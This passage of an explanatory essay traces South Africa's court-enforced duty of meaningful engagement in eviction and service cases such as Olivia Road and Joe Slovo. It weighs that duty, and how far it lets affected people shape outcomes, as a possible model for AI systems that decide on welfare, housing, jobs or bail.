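# Court-enforced duties to engage affected communities as a model for AI deployment

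## What does it mean for a court to enforce a duty to engage?

Meaningful engagement is a duty that South African courts place on public authorities. The Constitutional Court, the country's highest court, developed this duty in housing cases during the 2000s. Before a city evicts people who would be left homeless, for example, its officials must talk with them in good faith, find out how the eviction would affect them, and look for ways to avoid or reduce the harm. If the city doesn't talk with them, a court may refuse to allow the eviction.

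Similar conflicts arise when an organisation uses artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a welfare payment, a tenancy, a job or bail. South African judges have defined a duty to engage, enforced it and at times let it weaken. That experience bears on whether a court-enforced duty could work for these decisions too, and on what would keep it from becoming a formality.

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system or model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on or among people. If a welfare agency buys fraud-detection software, the software company is the developer and the agency is the deployer. A deployment is high-stakes if errors or design choices can deprive people of income, housing, liberty or work, or harm their health or safety.

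### From forced removals to enforceable rights

Under apartheid, eviction was a tool of racial policy. Statutes of 1913 and 1936 set aside 13% of the land for the African majority, and the Prevention of Illegal Squatting Act of 1951 helped the authorities clear black people from much of the rest. As the Constitutional Court of South Africa recounted in *Port Elizabeth Municipality v Various Occupiers* (2004), a court applying the 1951 Act had to decide only whether the occupation was unlawful. If it was, the occupiers were convicted and then immediately removed, even if they had lived on the land since birth and had lost permission to stay when the land changed owners.

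The democratic constitution reversed this. Section 26 of the *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* gives everyone the right to have access to adequate housing and requires the state to take reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve that right progressively. No one may be evicted from their home, or have it demolished, without a court order, which a judge may make only after considering all the relevant circumstances. People can enforce these rights in court. Katherine Savage, an acting judge of the Constitutional Court, points out in *Protecting Marginalised Groups through Constitutional Complaint* (2025) that many constitutions of the same period did not expressly make social rights enforceable.

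Parliament replaced the 1951 Act in 1998 with the Prevention of Illegal Eviction from and Unlawful Occupation of Land Act, known as PIE. As PIE stood in 2004, evicting an unlawful occupier without a court order was a crime, and a court could grant the order only if eviction was "just and equitable". When a public body applied for one, the judge had to weigh how the people came to be there, how long they had stayed and whether they had somewhere suitable to go. Even if the occupation was proved unlawful, the judge could order eviction but did not have to.

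Section 33 of the Constitution covers official decisions more widely. It entitles everyone to lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair administrative action, and to written reasons when such action harms their rights. South Africa's *Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, 2000* (PAJA) turns these rights into procedures. An official whose decision would materially harm someone's rights must give notice of it, allow a reasonable opportunity to respond, state the decision clearly and explain how to challenge it. If the decision affects the public or a group, the official can hold a public inquiry, publish the proposal and invite comments, do both, or follow another fair procedure.

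PAJA lets officials depart from its steps where that is reasonable and justifiable, and urgency and efficiency both count in favour of departing. The Act does not cover the executive or legislative functions of a municipal council. It does cover private bodies that exercise public power under a law or an agreement, which could matter when a company runs a system on the state's behalf.

### Grootboom and the test of reasonableness

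Section 26 leaves open how a judge should decide whether a government has done enough about housing. The Constitutional Court of South Africa answered that question in *Government of the Republic of South Africa v Grootboom* (2000), a case that began in Wallacedene, a shack settlement on the edge of Cape Town.

Wallacedene had no water, sewage or refuse services, and some residents had waited up to seven years for subsidised housing. In September 1998 Irene Grootboom and others began moving onto vacant private land nearby that was earmarked for low-cost homes. The owner went to court. A magistrate authorised the eviction and directed the parties and the municipality to mediate to find other land for the families, but no mediation took place. In May 1999 the municipality paid for the eviction, which was carried out a day early, and their homes were bulldozed and burnt. The families sheltered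 on a sports field under plastic sheeting as the winter rains began.

The High Court ordered the government to shelter the children and their parents, and suggested tents, portable latrines and a regular water supply as a bare minimum. On appeal, the South African Human Rights Commission and a university law centre asked the Constitutional Court to go further and recognise a "minimum core", a United Nations committee's idea that there is a basic level of each social right below which no state may fall. The judges declined, reasoning that people's needs differ, since some lack land, some a house and some only finance, and that the Court did not have the information the committee had gathered over years of reading states' reports.

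They asked instead whether the government's measures were reasonable. Under this test, now known as reasonableness review, a court asks whether the programme is coherent, whether it gives each level of government clear tasks and adequate means, and whether it is reasonably designed and carried out. The court does not ask whether a better policy was available or whether officials could have spent the money more wisely. A programme fails if it shuts out a significant part of society, and may fail if it improves the overall statistics while ignoring the people in the most urgent need.

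The Cape housing programme failed that last requirement. The judges called it a major achievement, but about 22,000 houses were built in the province each year while demand grew by 20,000 families, and the Cape Town metropolitan area alone was short of about 206,000 homes. At that rate the backlog would have lasted more than a century, and the programme offered nothing in the meantime to people with no land and no roof. The Court declared that this breached section 26.

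The Court did not give the families a right to shelter on demand. On the day of the hearing, the authorities offered them temporary accommodation and basic services. Four months later the families were back in court because the authorities had not kept to the offer, and the judges ordered the municipality to provide basic services. Even so, the final judgment was only a declaration. The Court set no date for the government to report back and left the monitoring to the Human Rights Commission. The authorities had broken a promise made during the litigation itself, which is an early reason to doubt that goodwill is enough.

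Scholars still disagree about the test. In Savage's account, David Bilchitz wants a guaranteed baseline, or "minimum core", regardless of the budget, while Sandra Liebenberg defends reasonableness as a way to hold governments to account without courts taking over their job. Savage adds that South Africa ratified the UN covenant behind the minimum core in 2015 and that the Court has not yet dealt with the consequences. The dispute matters for engagement because, if judges will not set what people must receive, much depends on how the authority decides.

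The judgment offers only a hint on that point. Justice Zak Yacoob, who wrote it, said he would have expected housing officials to engage with the settlers as soon as they learned of the occupation. Instead, the municipality did nothing while the settlement grew. A housing statute already required every level of government to consult meaningfully with communities affected by housing development. Yacoob thought the municipality might have broken it, but nobody had argued this, so the Court did not rule on it.

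### Port Elizabeth: talk first, then ask for the order

Four years later, the hint became a factor in a court's decision. Sixty-eight people, 23 of them children, were living in 29 shacks on private land in a suburb of Port Elizabeth. Most of the families had been there for eight years. After 1,600 people in the area, including the landowners, signed a petition, the municipality applied to evict the occupiers under PIE. The occupiers were willing to leave if they had somewhere to live without fear of another eviction. The municipality said it owed them no land beyond a place in its existing housing scheme, and that it would consider negotiating once it had the eviction order.

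The Constitutional Court refused the eviction. Justice Albie Sachs wrote that courts could encourage and require the two sides to join in "a pro-active and honest endeavour to find mutually acceptable solutions". He held that, unless there were special circumstances, it would not ordinarily be just and equitable to evict people if the parties had not attempted proper discussions and, where appropriate, mediation. He reasoned that mediation saves legal costs and that a mediator can find a way round sticking points that litigation would harden. He also based the requirement on dignity. Officials should not treat occupiers as faceless squatters, and occupiers had to look for solutions too.

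The court refused the eviction order on four grounds: officials' failure to engage with the occupiers, the length of the occupation, the lack of any pressing need for the land, and the fact that this was a small group who seemed genuinely homeless. The judgment therefore does not settle whether failure to engage would defeat an eviction on its own. Sachs also wrote that courts should be reluctant to evict settled people without a reasonable alternative, but that a municipality has no unqualified duty to supply one.

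The Court also considered ordering mediation. Neither side fully supported the idea, and Sachs decided it was too late. Mediation works best while both sides are still unsure who will win, and by then the case had been through three courts.

### Informing, consulting, engaging, obtaining consent

Lilian Chenwi and Kate Tissington observe that judges have at times used "engagement", "consultation" and "mediation" as if they meant the same thing. They make this point in *Engaging meaningfully with government on socio-economic rights* (2010), a guide for communities.

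Suppose a school plans to cancel a bus route. If it sends parents a letter announcing the change, it has informed them. If it asks for their views and then decides alone, it has consulted them. To engage them, the school must share the facts, hear how the change would affect each family, consider the parents' alternatives (such as a shared route or a later start), and give them a serious answer before making a final decision. If the school can cancel the route only when the parents agree, it needs their consent.

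South African law has examples of each. PAJA's requirements of notice and reasons are duties to inform. Its comment procedure is consultation, since the official must consider the comments but may then go ahead with or without changes. Consent requirements are rarer, but the Constitution requires informed consent for medical and scientific experiments.

Engagement falls between consultation and consent, but exactly where is disputed. Chenwi and Tissington write that consultation is usually a single step before a decision, while engagement continues through planning, implementation and evaluation. They also write that the parties to an engagement make the final decision together. The judgments do not require joint decisions. In the Port Elizabeth case, Sachs said that compulsory mediation compels the parties to take part, but not to reach a settlement.

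The school bus also shows the difference between a procedural duty and a substantive minimum. A duty to engage is procedural because it governs how the school reaches its decision, so the school could consult the parents well and still cancel the bus. A rule that no child may have to walk more than two kilometres is a substantive minimum, which the school must meet whatever happens in the meetings. In eviction cases the obvious candidate for such a minimum is alternative accommodation, and the tents and latrines that the High Court ordered in Grootboom would have been a minimum of this kind.

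### What a court can do

The strength of a duty depends on what happens when someone breaks it. Under section 172 of the Constitution, in the amended text that the South African Government publishes, a court must declare unconstitutional conduct invalid and may then make any order that is "just and equitable". Judges have a wide choice of remedies because, as Savage notes, the Constitutional Court has done little to spell out what this phrase requires and chooses remedies case by case.

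- A court can refuse an order that the authority needs, as happened to the municipality in Port Elizabeth.
- It can set aside a decision, which cancels it.
- It can remit the matter, which sends the cancelled decision back to the authority to take again, with or without directions from the judge.
- It can suspend a declaration of invalidity for a time, so that the authority can correct the fault before the declaration takes effect.
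- It can make an engagement order, which tells the parties to engage with each other.
- It can supervise, which means keeping control of the case after the order, usually by requiring reports.

The remedies put pressure on an authority at different times. A court can refuse an eviction order while people are still in their homes, but it can set a decision aside only after the authority has made it, when the homes may already have been demolished. PAJA allows a court to award compensation or substitute its own decision only in exceptional cases. A supervised engagement order comes closest to enforcing the engagement itself, and the Constitutional Court first tried one in *Occupiers of 51 Olivia Road v City of Johannesburg* (2008).

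## What did the Constitutional Court require in Olivia Road?

The case is named after 51 Olivia Road, the address of San Jose, a sixteen-storey block of flats in Berea, near the centre of Johannesburg. Its owners fell into arrears on their property taxes and abandoned it, and poor people moved in. In the Supreme Court of Appeal, one level below the Constitutional Court, Judge Louis Harms (2007) cited figures ranging from 146 to about 600 occupants in *City of Johannesburg v Rand Properties (Pty) Ltd*. About 23 other people lived at 197 Main Street, in a workshop with no water, electricity or toilet and an upper floor destroyed by fire.

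City officials who inspected San Jose in August 2003 found sewage on every floor, unusable fire hydrants and unsafe wiring. In its *First Respondent's Written Argument* to the Constitutional Court, the City of Johannesburg pointed out that firefighters carry enough air for 30 minutes and would need all of it to climb to the upper floors. The occupiers largely accepted the description but said the building had been in that state for years. Many had no realistic alternative near their work. One mother of two lived on a child support grant of R340, while the cheapest unsubsidised room in the inner city cost about R850 a month.

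The City relied on a 1977 building safety law that allowed it to order people out of any building if it thought this necessary for someone's safety. Anyone who stayed committed an offence and could be fined up to R100 a day. The City was also trying to regenerate the inner city and raise property values, partly by clearing slum buildings. About 67,000 people lived in such buildings, and the occupiers said they were acting for all of them as well as for themselves.

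### Two courts, two answers

In March 2006 Judge Jajbhay of the Johannesburg High Court refused to order the occupiers' eviction. He declared that the City's housing programme failed inner-city residents in crisis, told the City to devise and carry out a better one, and barred it from evicting the occupiers until it had done so or had found them adequate accommodation. According to the Dullah Omar Institute's case summary, *City of Johannesburg v Rand Properties (Pty) Ltd and Others*, the occupiers had also asked for a structural interdict, which usually requires an authority to report back under court supervision. Jajbhay's order did not require any reports.

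A year later the Supreme Court of Appeal reversed him. Harms held that the City's power to clear a dangerous building did not depend on its ability to rehouse the people inside, and the court gave the occupiers a month to leave. The City still had to offer a temporary place to live to those in desperate need. It had to provide a waterproof structure, basic sanitation, water and refuse collection. The City could choose any location within its boundaries, and had to consult the occupiers about it only if they asked.

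The occupiers had argued that the City should have heard them before ordering them out. The City replied that its court application gave them a hearing, since they could file affidavits opposing it. Harms thought consultation was generally desirable but held that the City could skip it in a crisis, although the City had taken about ten months after its first inspection to issue the notice to San Jose's residents.

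The Community Law Centre and COHRE, which joined the case as friends of the court, disputed the City's reply in their *Submissions of the Amici Curiae*. They argued that poor people should not have to pay for a lawyer and fight a High Court case to get their views considered. They added that a conscientious official asks what the best decision would be, whereas a judge reviewing the decision asks only whether it was lawful and rational, so by the time a case reaches a judge, nobody is asking what would be best.

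### An order between argument and judgment

The Constitutional Court heard the appeal on 28 August 2007. The Mail & Guardian's *Top court reserves judgement on city evictions* (2007) reports that Deputy Chief Justice Moseneke urged the parties to settle, and that Justice Yacoob raised the possibility of ordering the City to consult and negotiate properly. Jeremy Gauntlett, for the City, was willing to consult the residents of the two buildings but not a class of 67,000. Paul Kennedy, for the occupiers, said his clients distrusted the City and wanted water and refuse collection immediately. Gauntlett answered that damaged plumbing made it impossible to supply water to one of the buildings.

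Two days later, the Constitutional Court of South Africa ordered the City and the occupiers to engage with each other "meaningfully", as soon as they could, to resolve their differences in the light of the Constitution and their rights and duties. They also had to discuss how to make the buildings as safe and healthy as was reasonably practicable. Both sides had to file affidavits by 3 October reporting the results, which the judges would consider in their judgment and in any further directions.

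The judges did not specify who should attend, how often the parties should meet or what the City should offer. Instead, they put pressure on the parties by setting a date for them to report back before the Court gave judgment. The dispute had already reached a third court, as had the one in Port Elizabeth, where Sachs thought it was too late to order mediation. In Olivia Road, however, the City's lawyer had agreed to talk, and neither side yet knew who would win.

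After two extensions, the parties signed an agreement on 29 October. The City agreed to install chemical toilets and fire extinguishers, clean the buildings, deliver refuse bags and close off a lift shaft. Yacoob wrote in paragraph 25 of his judgment that the City had to finish this work within 21 working days of signature, but in paragraph 27 that the work was to begin after 21 days. The City also agreed to provide water, as Business Day's *Jo'burg may not evict residents of derelict buildings* (2007) reported.

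All the occupiers would get rooms in inner-city buildings that the City was renovating, including an old hospital, and would pay no more than 25% of their income in rent. They had to move by 18 February 2008, although the buildings were not ready until that August. The rooms were temporary, until the City had developed permanent housing in consultation with them.

The occupiers got more from these talks than the Supreme Court of Appeal had given them. Harms had held that they had no right to housing in the inner city and criticised them for insisting on it. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the order. Moray Hathorn, Lauren Royston and Stuart Wilson, who advised the occupiers, wrote in Business Day that the City stopped refusing to provide alternative accommodation during the engagement. But the City had already begun converting seven inner-city buildings into short-stay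 shelters before the order, and at the hearing Yacoob acknowledged that the City's approach had changed.

Most of the agreement needed the Constitutional Court's approval to take effect, which the Court gave on 5 November. It had never approved a settlement in this way before. Yacoob later explained that the test was whether the agreement was a reasonable response to the engagement (paragraph 28). He said the judges had looked at the terms because they had ordered the talks and the report, the City was about to spend a lot of money, and both sides would have been left in a difficult position if the Court had later found the terms unreasonable (paragraph 29). He added that courts will not always approve such agreements (paragraph 30).

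### Where the duty comes from

Yacoob delivered the judgment on 19 February 2008, and all nine other judges agreed. No party had directly raised the need for meaningful engagement (paragraph 9). The occupiers came closest when they claimed a right to a hearing, based partly on the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act (PAJA). Yacoob instead derived the duty to engage from the Constitution.

He started with dignity, quoting the statement in *Grootboom* that the state must treat human beings as human beings (paragraph 10). He then recalled his own remark in that case about officials engaging with the settlers, and what Sachs had said in *Port Elizabeth* about face-to-face discussion (paragraphs 11 and 12). Local government must also provide services, promote social and economic development, encourage communities to take part in local affairs, and respect and protect constitutional rights.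 He thought dignity and life were the most important of those rights here. A municipality that ejects people without first engaging with them acts in a way "broadly at odds" with these duties taken together (paragraph 16).

That is rather loose language for a legal obligation, but Yacoob found a firmer basis in section 26(2), which requires reasonable measures to provide access to housing. *Grootboom* had extended the test of reasonableness to every step the state takes. An eviction that may leave someone homeless is such a step, so the municipality must act reasonably towards that person (paragraph 17). Yacoob concluded that it must engage with them and respond reasonably to what emerges. Section 26(3) makes the duty enforceable, because a judge must consider the relevant circumstances, which include whether the municipality has engaged (paragraph 18).

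Basing the duty on section 26 rather than PAJA made a practical difference. Harms had allowed the City to skip the hearing that PAJA normally requires. The duty in Olivia Road arises from the threat of homelessness and also covers what the City offers after listening. Yacoob never ruled on the occupiers' PAJA claim because the settlement had made a ruling unnecessary (paragraph 39).

The duty's reach beyond housing is less clear. Yacoob relied mainly on a housing right, but the Constitution also requires the state to act reasonably over health care, food, water and social security. Chenwi and Tissington think the duty covers these too, and write that the state must engage with people before taking a final decision that would affect their social security.

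### What engagement involves

Yacoob defined engagement as a two-way process in which the City and the people about to become homeless talk to each other meaningfully to achieve certain objectives. Where a city wants to evict people, he listed five things that they should try to establish (paragraph 14):

- what the consequences of the eviction might be
- whether the city could help to relieve them
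- whether it was possible to make the buildings relatively safe and healthy for the time being
- whether the city had any obligations to the occupiers
- when and how it could or would meet those obligations.

The list is open-ended. None of its five items directly concerns whether the eviction should go ahead, so officials who had already made up their minds could discuss them all. Yacoob addressed this later in the judgment, writing that the City must decide about an eviction after engaging, taking into account the risk of homelessness and what it could do about it (paragraph 44).

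That paragraph also addressed how the City was organised. One department had decided to clear the buildings without considering that people would become homeless, because it regarded housing as another department's concern. "There is a single City," Yacoob wrote, and it must make one decision that takes both duties into account. *Public Authorities Must Consult with People before Evicting Them*, Phoebe Knowles's note on the case for the Human Rights Law Centre, concludes that an authority cannot rely on another department's decision to justify limiting someone's rights.

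The Court said the City should have engaged with the occupiers "both individually and collectively" (paragraph 13). A meeting with a residents' committee might settle when everyone will move, but it could easily miss that one resident begs in the city centre and another has to get two children to school. If officials only interview households one by one, the residents cannot bargain as a group.

Some people may be too vulnerable to see why engagement matters, and may refuse to take part. The municipality must then make reasonable efforts to engage them, and may proceed without engagement only if those efforts fail. Because of this vulnerability, Yacoob wanted "careful and sensitive people" to run the municipality's side of the process (paragraph 15).

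The occupiers had obligations too. Both sides had to act reasonably and in good faith, and residents could not derail the process with unreasonable, non-negotiable demands (paragraph 20). Yacoob encouraged civil society organisations to help. Their help matters because it is harder for residents without running water to negotiate in good faith with a city that has lawyers and housing officials.

What the City must offer depends on the circumstances. It might be reasonable to provide permanent housing in one case and no housing at all in another, and the City need not go beyond its available resources (paragraph 18). A court therefore reviews the City's response as well as its discussions with occupiers, but Yacoob did not set a minimum that every occupier must receive.

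Yacoob thought that having 67,000 people in unsafe buildings strengthened the case for meaningful engagement, despite the objection that engaging with so many was impractical. The City must have known when it adopted its regeneration strategy in 2003 that the strategy would lead to many evictions, so it could have set up a structure with skilled staff for engagement then. Johannesburg could not improvise as a small municipality with one or two evictions a year could (paragraph 19).

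A municipality that goes to court for an eviction must ordinarily give the judge a complete and accurate account of the engagement, including its own efforts (paragraph 21). Yacoob wrote that secrecy is counter-productive. If there was no engagement, or the municipality responded unreasonably, that would ordinarily be "a weighty consideration" against an eviction order. The word "ordinarily" allows for exceptions, and even a weighty consideration can be outweighed, for example by an imminent danger to life. In this case, Yacoob held that the Supreme Court of Appeal should not have ordered the eviction because the city had failed to engage (paragraph 23).

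The Court said that engagement should normally come before litigation, unless urgency or some other compelling reason prevents it (paragraph 30). In Olivia Road it came after four years of dispute, and the Court made the City pay the occupiers' legal costs in all three courts because early engagement would have made the case unnecessary (paragraph 53). Ray (2010), in *Engagement's Possibilities and Limits as a Socioeconomic Rights Remedy*, distinguishes engagement during litigation from political engagement, and argues that political engagement has the greater potential if it is well structured and civil society organisations commit to it for the long term.

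The court also narrowed the criminal offence of ignoring a notice to leave. Under the 1977 law, people could be convicted before any court had considered whether to evict them. Yacoob held that this undermined section 26(3), and limited the offence to people who stay after receiving a court's eviction order (paragraphs 49 to 51). Otherwise, a city could have used the threat of prosecution to empty a building without talking to the occupants.

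### What the Court left undecided

The agreement dealt with the occupiers' temporary housing. The occupiers still wanted the Court to rule on permanent housing for themselves and on the City's plan for the thousands of others in unsafe buildings. They said the talks about permanent housing had suffered because the City had no concrete plan. The City then produced a plan and asked the Court to consider it. The occupiers asked for 30 days to respond if the Court was going to do so.

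Yacoob declined to assess the City's plan (paragraphs 32 to 36). It differed from the one before the High Court, and he did not want the Constitutional Court to be the first and last court to judge it. He preferred specific complaints, which particular occupiers could take to the High Court, to a general claim about future evictions. He also saw "every reason to believe" that the negotiations would continue in good faith and expected the City to treat other occupiers in the same way.

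The point about the lower courts is fair, since no judge had yet heard evidence on the new plan. The prediction of good faith had less support. The City had cooperated for two months while the Court was waiting for the City's report, and its lawyer had told the same judges that it would not consult the 67,000. There was some evidence for the prediction, since Business Day reported that the City had promised R300 million for inner-city regeneration and 50,000 to 75,000 homes there by 2015.

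Jajbhay's ruling was the only order that covered all inner-city residents in crisis. The Supreme Court of Appeal had overturned it, and Yacoob agreed that it could not stand, because later events had made it out of date. The order of 5 November covered only the occupiers who had signed the agreement, so the other residents no longer had an order covering them.

Everyone else got only a rule for judges to apply in future cases. The rule is valuable because it binds every municipality that wants to evict people who could become homeless. However, a court can apply it only when a case arrives, usually one building at a time. Yacoob wrote that a large city needs structured engagement, but he did not order Johannesburg to set up any structure, meet a deadline or report on its progress.

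The friends of the court, Community Law Centre and COHRE, had proposed a modest way to fill this gap. They asked the Court to make the City report publicly, perhaps every six months, on what it had done to meet its housing obligations, what it would do next and when. The City would still have chosen its own policy. They argued that reporting was necessary because the people most affected were unlikely to be able to come to court themselves. Yacoob did not discuss the proposal, and his answer that people could always go to the High Court assumes they would be able to, which the two groups doubted.

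After a settlement, the people best placed to argue for everyone else also leave the litigation. Once the 400 or so occupiers had somewhere to live, the claim of the other thousands was no longer part of an urgent dispute. The human rights network ESCR-Net, in *Occupiers of 51 Olivia Road, Berea Township and 197 Main Street, Johannesburg*, counts the case as a victory but warns that negotiated settlements may let courts avoid difficult questions whose answers would help people in a similar position.

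Later events support the warning. In 2025 allAfrica reported that a judge had ordered the City to pay a property company more than R12 million because it had not obeyed a court order to house 249 occupiers of another inner-city building, in a case that began in 2012. Even the Olivia Road agreement promised permanent housing without setting a date, and Daily Maverick (2015) found residents still living in the supposedly temporary hospital building.

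### Is engagement a joint decision?

Yacoob's judgment describes the decision about eviction as one for the City to make after engagement (paragraph 44). It does not support the view in Chenwi and Tissington's guide that the parties to an engagement make the final decision together. The judgment allows a municipality to proceed if its reasonable efforts to engage fail (paragraph 15) and accepts that it may sometimes be reasonable to offer no housing (paragraph 18). The Olivia Road agreement was a joint decision, since both sides had to sign it, but it left the City to develop the permanent housing "in consultation with" the occupiers.

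The guide is inconsistent about the aim of engagement. In a later chapter, Chenwi and Tissington write that engagement should aim mainly at mutual understanding and respect rather than agreement, citing *Joe Slovo*, a 2009 case in which the Constitutional Court ordered engagement as part of an eviction order. If the parties need not agree, someone must make the final decision, and in these cases the authority does, subject to review by a court.

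The guide is more useful than the judgment on practical matters. It advises officials to choose a venue that most people can reach, use the languages they speak and tell them beforehand what the meeting will cover. It advises community leaders to hold fair elections for representatives and take every decision back to the residents before it becomes final. The guide also rules out meetings meant to persuade people to accept a decision officials have already made, which fits what Yacoob wrote about deciding after engagement.

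The difference over joint decisions could hurt the residents the guide is meant to help. If they believe they have a veto, they might turn down a reasonable offer and wait for a better one. The municipality could then go to court with a record of its efforts and argue that the residents had been the unreasonable side.

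## Does engagement give people power over the outcome?

In Olivia Road, Yacoob left the decision about an eviction to the city but required it to engage before deciding. Sixteen months later, in *Residents of Joe Slovo Community, Western Cape v Thubelisha Homes and Others* (2009), the Constitutional Court of South Africa approved a much larger eviction. Officials had held many meetings with the residents, often only to announce what they had already decided.

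### The move to Delft

Joe Slovo, a shack settlement beside the main highway into Cape Town, the N2, had about 20,000 residents, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Evictions Must be Just, Equitable and Reasonable*. The government wanted to build formal housing there as a pilot for Breaking New Ground, its national policy for upgrading informal settlements. To clear the land, it planned to move the residents to temporary units in Delft, much further from the city where many of them worked.

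Many residents welcomed the project at first. Ray writes that the City and the developer had promised most residents low-rent homes on the site. None of the homes in the first of three phases had the lowest rents that residents said they had been promised, and the second phase was for buyers with mortgages. Residents protested, at one point blocking the highway with burning tyres. Thubelisha Homes, the government company developing the site, then applied with the national and provincial housing ministers for an eviction order under PIE.

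The High Court granted it in March 2008, three weeks after the Olivia Road judgment. The judge mentioned engagement only in passing and took the number of meetings as a sign that there had been enough.

At the Constitutional Court hearing that August, Moseneke again suggested that the two sides talk, but this time they reached no agreement. The residents no longer trusted the government to negotiate seriously or to keep its word. They also wanted a ruling on whether PIE applied to them. The City had let them live there for years, and if that amounted to consent, they were not unlawful occupiers.

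### Approval despite the criticism

Five judges gave separate reasons in June 2009, and the whole Court agreed on the order. All five accepted that the residents had been unlawful occupiers when the case began and that the authorities had acted reasonably in seeking the eviction. Yacoob held that the City had never consented to the residents' presence, while the other four held that it had consented conditionally and later withdrawn its consent.

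Sachs wrote that officials had often used consultation meetings to pass on decisions already made instead of involving residents in making them (paragraph 378). Residents had to deal first with national officials, then with provincial and finally with local ones (paragraph 379).

The Court nevertheless found the process reasonable. In its view, engagement did not have to be perfect or produce agreement on every aspect of the move. Marius Pieterse defends this result in *Socio-economic Rights Adjudication and Democratic Urban Governance*, noting that thousands of people had already moved to make way for the project and that officials had responded to some complaints, for example by offering free transport from Delft to schools and workplaces.

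Justice Sandile Ngcobo wrote that engagement required both sides to act in good faith, as in Olivia Road, but did not require them to agree on every issue (paragraph 244). "Ultimately, the decision lies with the government," he wrote, although residents' concerns must inform it.

The residents had argued that engagement could be meaningful only if the parties met as equals, "without the eviction order hanging over them" (paragraph 402). Sachs replied that the Court was ordering engagement suited to the stage the process had reached, which did not include reopening the basic terms of the scheme (paragraph 405). This part of Joe Slovo weakened the duty most, because officials who had failed to involve residents in the decision to move them did not have to go back and do so, and residents could negotiate only how they would leave.

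### What the order secured

The order was still better for residents than the High Court's. The Constitutional Court of South Africa based it on a draft from the authorities. Each household would get a temporary unit of at least 24 square metres, with electricity, a tarred road, and toilets and water that households might have to share. The authorities also had to give 70% of the low-cost homes on the site to current residents and to former residents who had left at the authorities' request. The authorities had already promised this, but the order let residents return to the Court if they broke that promise. In Grootboom, the authorities had gone back on an offer they made during the litigation.

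The order covered 70% of the houses, though in one passage Ray describes it as a commitment to let 70% of the residents return. The authorities expected to build at least 1,500 houses, and 70% of 1,500 is 1,050, for a community of more than 4,000 families. Unless the government built far more, most families would not have got a home.

The Court ordered engagement at two points. The parties had until 30 June, twenty days after the judgment, to try to agree on a different timetable and on anything else they both wished to discuss. Without a new timetable, the residents would have to leave in stages over 45 weeks. Officials also had to meet the affected households at least a week before each move to learn about each household's circumstances and discuss practical details, including transport, its new unit and its place on the waiting list for permanent housing. Both sides had to report to the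 Court by 1 December.

De Vos (2009), in *A (partial) victory for Joe Slovo residents*, criticised the judges for lacking compassion. Days later, as Ray recounts, he suggested that the long list of topics and the continuing supervision might force the government to negotiate a revised plan after all. That was optimistic because, before the moves began, the parties had to discuss other matters only if both agreed to, so the government could decline to discuss the plan itself. The Court later discharged the eviction order, which the Mail & Guardian reported had been suspended for more than a year.

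### Would a refusal have been a veto?

The judges justified the eviction partly by its effect on other people. Justice Kate O'Regan gave heavy weight to the thousands of households that had already cooperated in the hope of getting permanent homes sooner (paragraph 303). Sachs made a similar point (paragraph 398). *Still thinking about the remarkable Residents of Joe Slovo case* (2009), a blog post sympathetic to the Court, argues that refusing the relocation would have given the remaining residents, and others in later cases, a veto that might benefit neither them nor the people waiting for homes.

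But residents do not gain a veto when a court refuses an eviction order. A municipality that loses because it did not talk to them properly can do so and apply again. If they still refuse to move, a judge decides whether eviction is just and equitable. Sachs described the court's role under PIE as making a fresh decision on all the circumstances (paragraph 393). The residents would have gained time and a stronger position in the talks, but a judge would still have made the final decision.

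O'Regan's point is about the harm caused by delay, and it is much stronger on that ground. Nobody urgently needed the land in Port Elizabeth, but here other poor families had given up their homes for a project that could not continue until the site was empty.

How much that should count depends on whether the site really had to be empty. Government policy favoured upgrading settlements in phases, with people still living there (paragraph 364), but the Court accepted the authorities' view that this was impossible at Joe Slovo. If they were right, proper engagement might have changed little except the dates and the terms, but otherwise it might have produced a plan that let people stay, which the residents never had a fair chance to argue for.

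The reasoning also gives officials a reason to move quickly. The more households they relocate before engaging properly, the more people a delay would hurt, and the stronger their case in court. The Law Society of South Africa's *Professional Affairs Newsletter* (2026) reports that judges took a different view in a 2026 ruling on the Wild Coast. They held that participation should take place while it can still inform the decision, not after a company has obtained its rights and spent heavily.

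### Water meters and provincial borders

Four months after Joe Slovo, the Constitutional Court of South Africa was again lenient about consultation in *Mazibuko v City of Johannesburg* (2009). The City had installed prepaid water meters in Phiri, a poor part of Soweto. Each household received six free kilolitres a month, and the meter then cut off the supply until someone bought more. Most households in established suburbs could use extra water on credit. Lindiwe Mazibuko and four other residents sued because the free water was not enough for large households like theirs.

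They also argued that the City had introduced the meters through an unfair process. The High Court of South Africa had been more critical of the process in *S v Mazibuko* (2008), but the Constitutional Court rejected the argument, as ESCR-Net's *Lindiwe Mazibuko & Others v City of Johannesburg & Others* records. The City had gone door to door and held public meetings. Only a fraction of households had refused the new system, and a survey found that people were generally satisfied.

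Pieterse supports the ruling but concedes that the judges may have been too quick to treat acquiescence as approval. People cannot go without water while they wait for a better offer, so the number who accepted a meter is weak evidence that consultation persuaded them.

O'Regan, who wrote the judgment, declined to decide how much water the Constitution guarantees. She thought lawsuits over social rights should make governments account for their policies between elections, and that this one had done so. While the case was under way, the City began letting poor households apply for extra free water. The timing suggests that the lawsuit did more for large households than the earlier consultation.

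At about the same time, in *Joseph v City of Johannesburg*, the Court ruled for tenants whose electricity the City had cut off without warning. They had paid their landlord, who had not paid the City. The City argued that it owed them nothing because they had no contract with it. The Court disagreed and required the City to give residents notice and enough time to make enquiries, get legal advice and organise. The Court did not require meaningful engagement before every disconnection.

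The Constitutional Court of South Africa has also refused to give communities control over legislation. In *Poverty Alleviation Network and Others v President of the Republic* (2010), residents of Matatiele challenged a constitutional amendment that moved their area into another province. Legislatures have a constitutional duty to involve the public, and in *Doctors for Life* the Court had struck down statutes because Parliament had not done enough to meet it. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Right to Public Participation Requires Reasonable Opportunity to be Heard* explains that, under the Matatiele ruling, legislators must give people a reasonable opportunity to express their views and must properly consider them, but need not follow them.

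In an earlier border dispute, *Merafong* (2008), residents objected to their municipality's transfer out of the wealthy province of Gauteng and said that the government had consulted them only after deciding. The Court found that the legislature had considered their views. It acknowledged that the government might have been discourteous, but told the residents to seek redress through politics. They boycotted local elections and kept protesting, and the legislature eventually returned the municipality to Gauteng. Pieterse counts this in the Court's favour because politics did give the residents what they wanted, but they won through sustained protest after the official consultation had failed them.

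### When the law requires consent

South African law does let some people refuse. The Interim Protection of Informal Land Rights Act of 1996 (IPILRA) protects people whose land rights are insecure because earlier law did not recognise customary ownership. Nobody may take these rights without consent, though the state can still expropriate the land. A community that holds land together decides according to its customs, which under the Act include a majority vote at a properly announced meeting.

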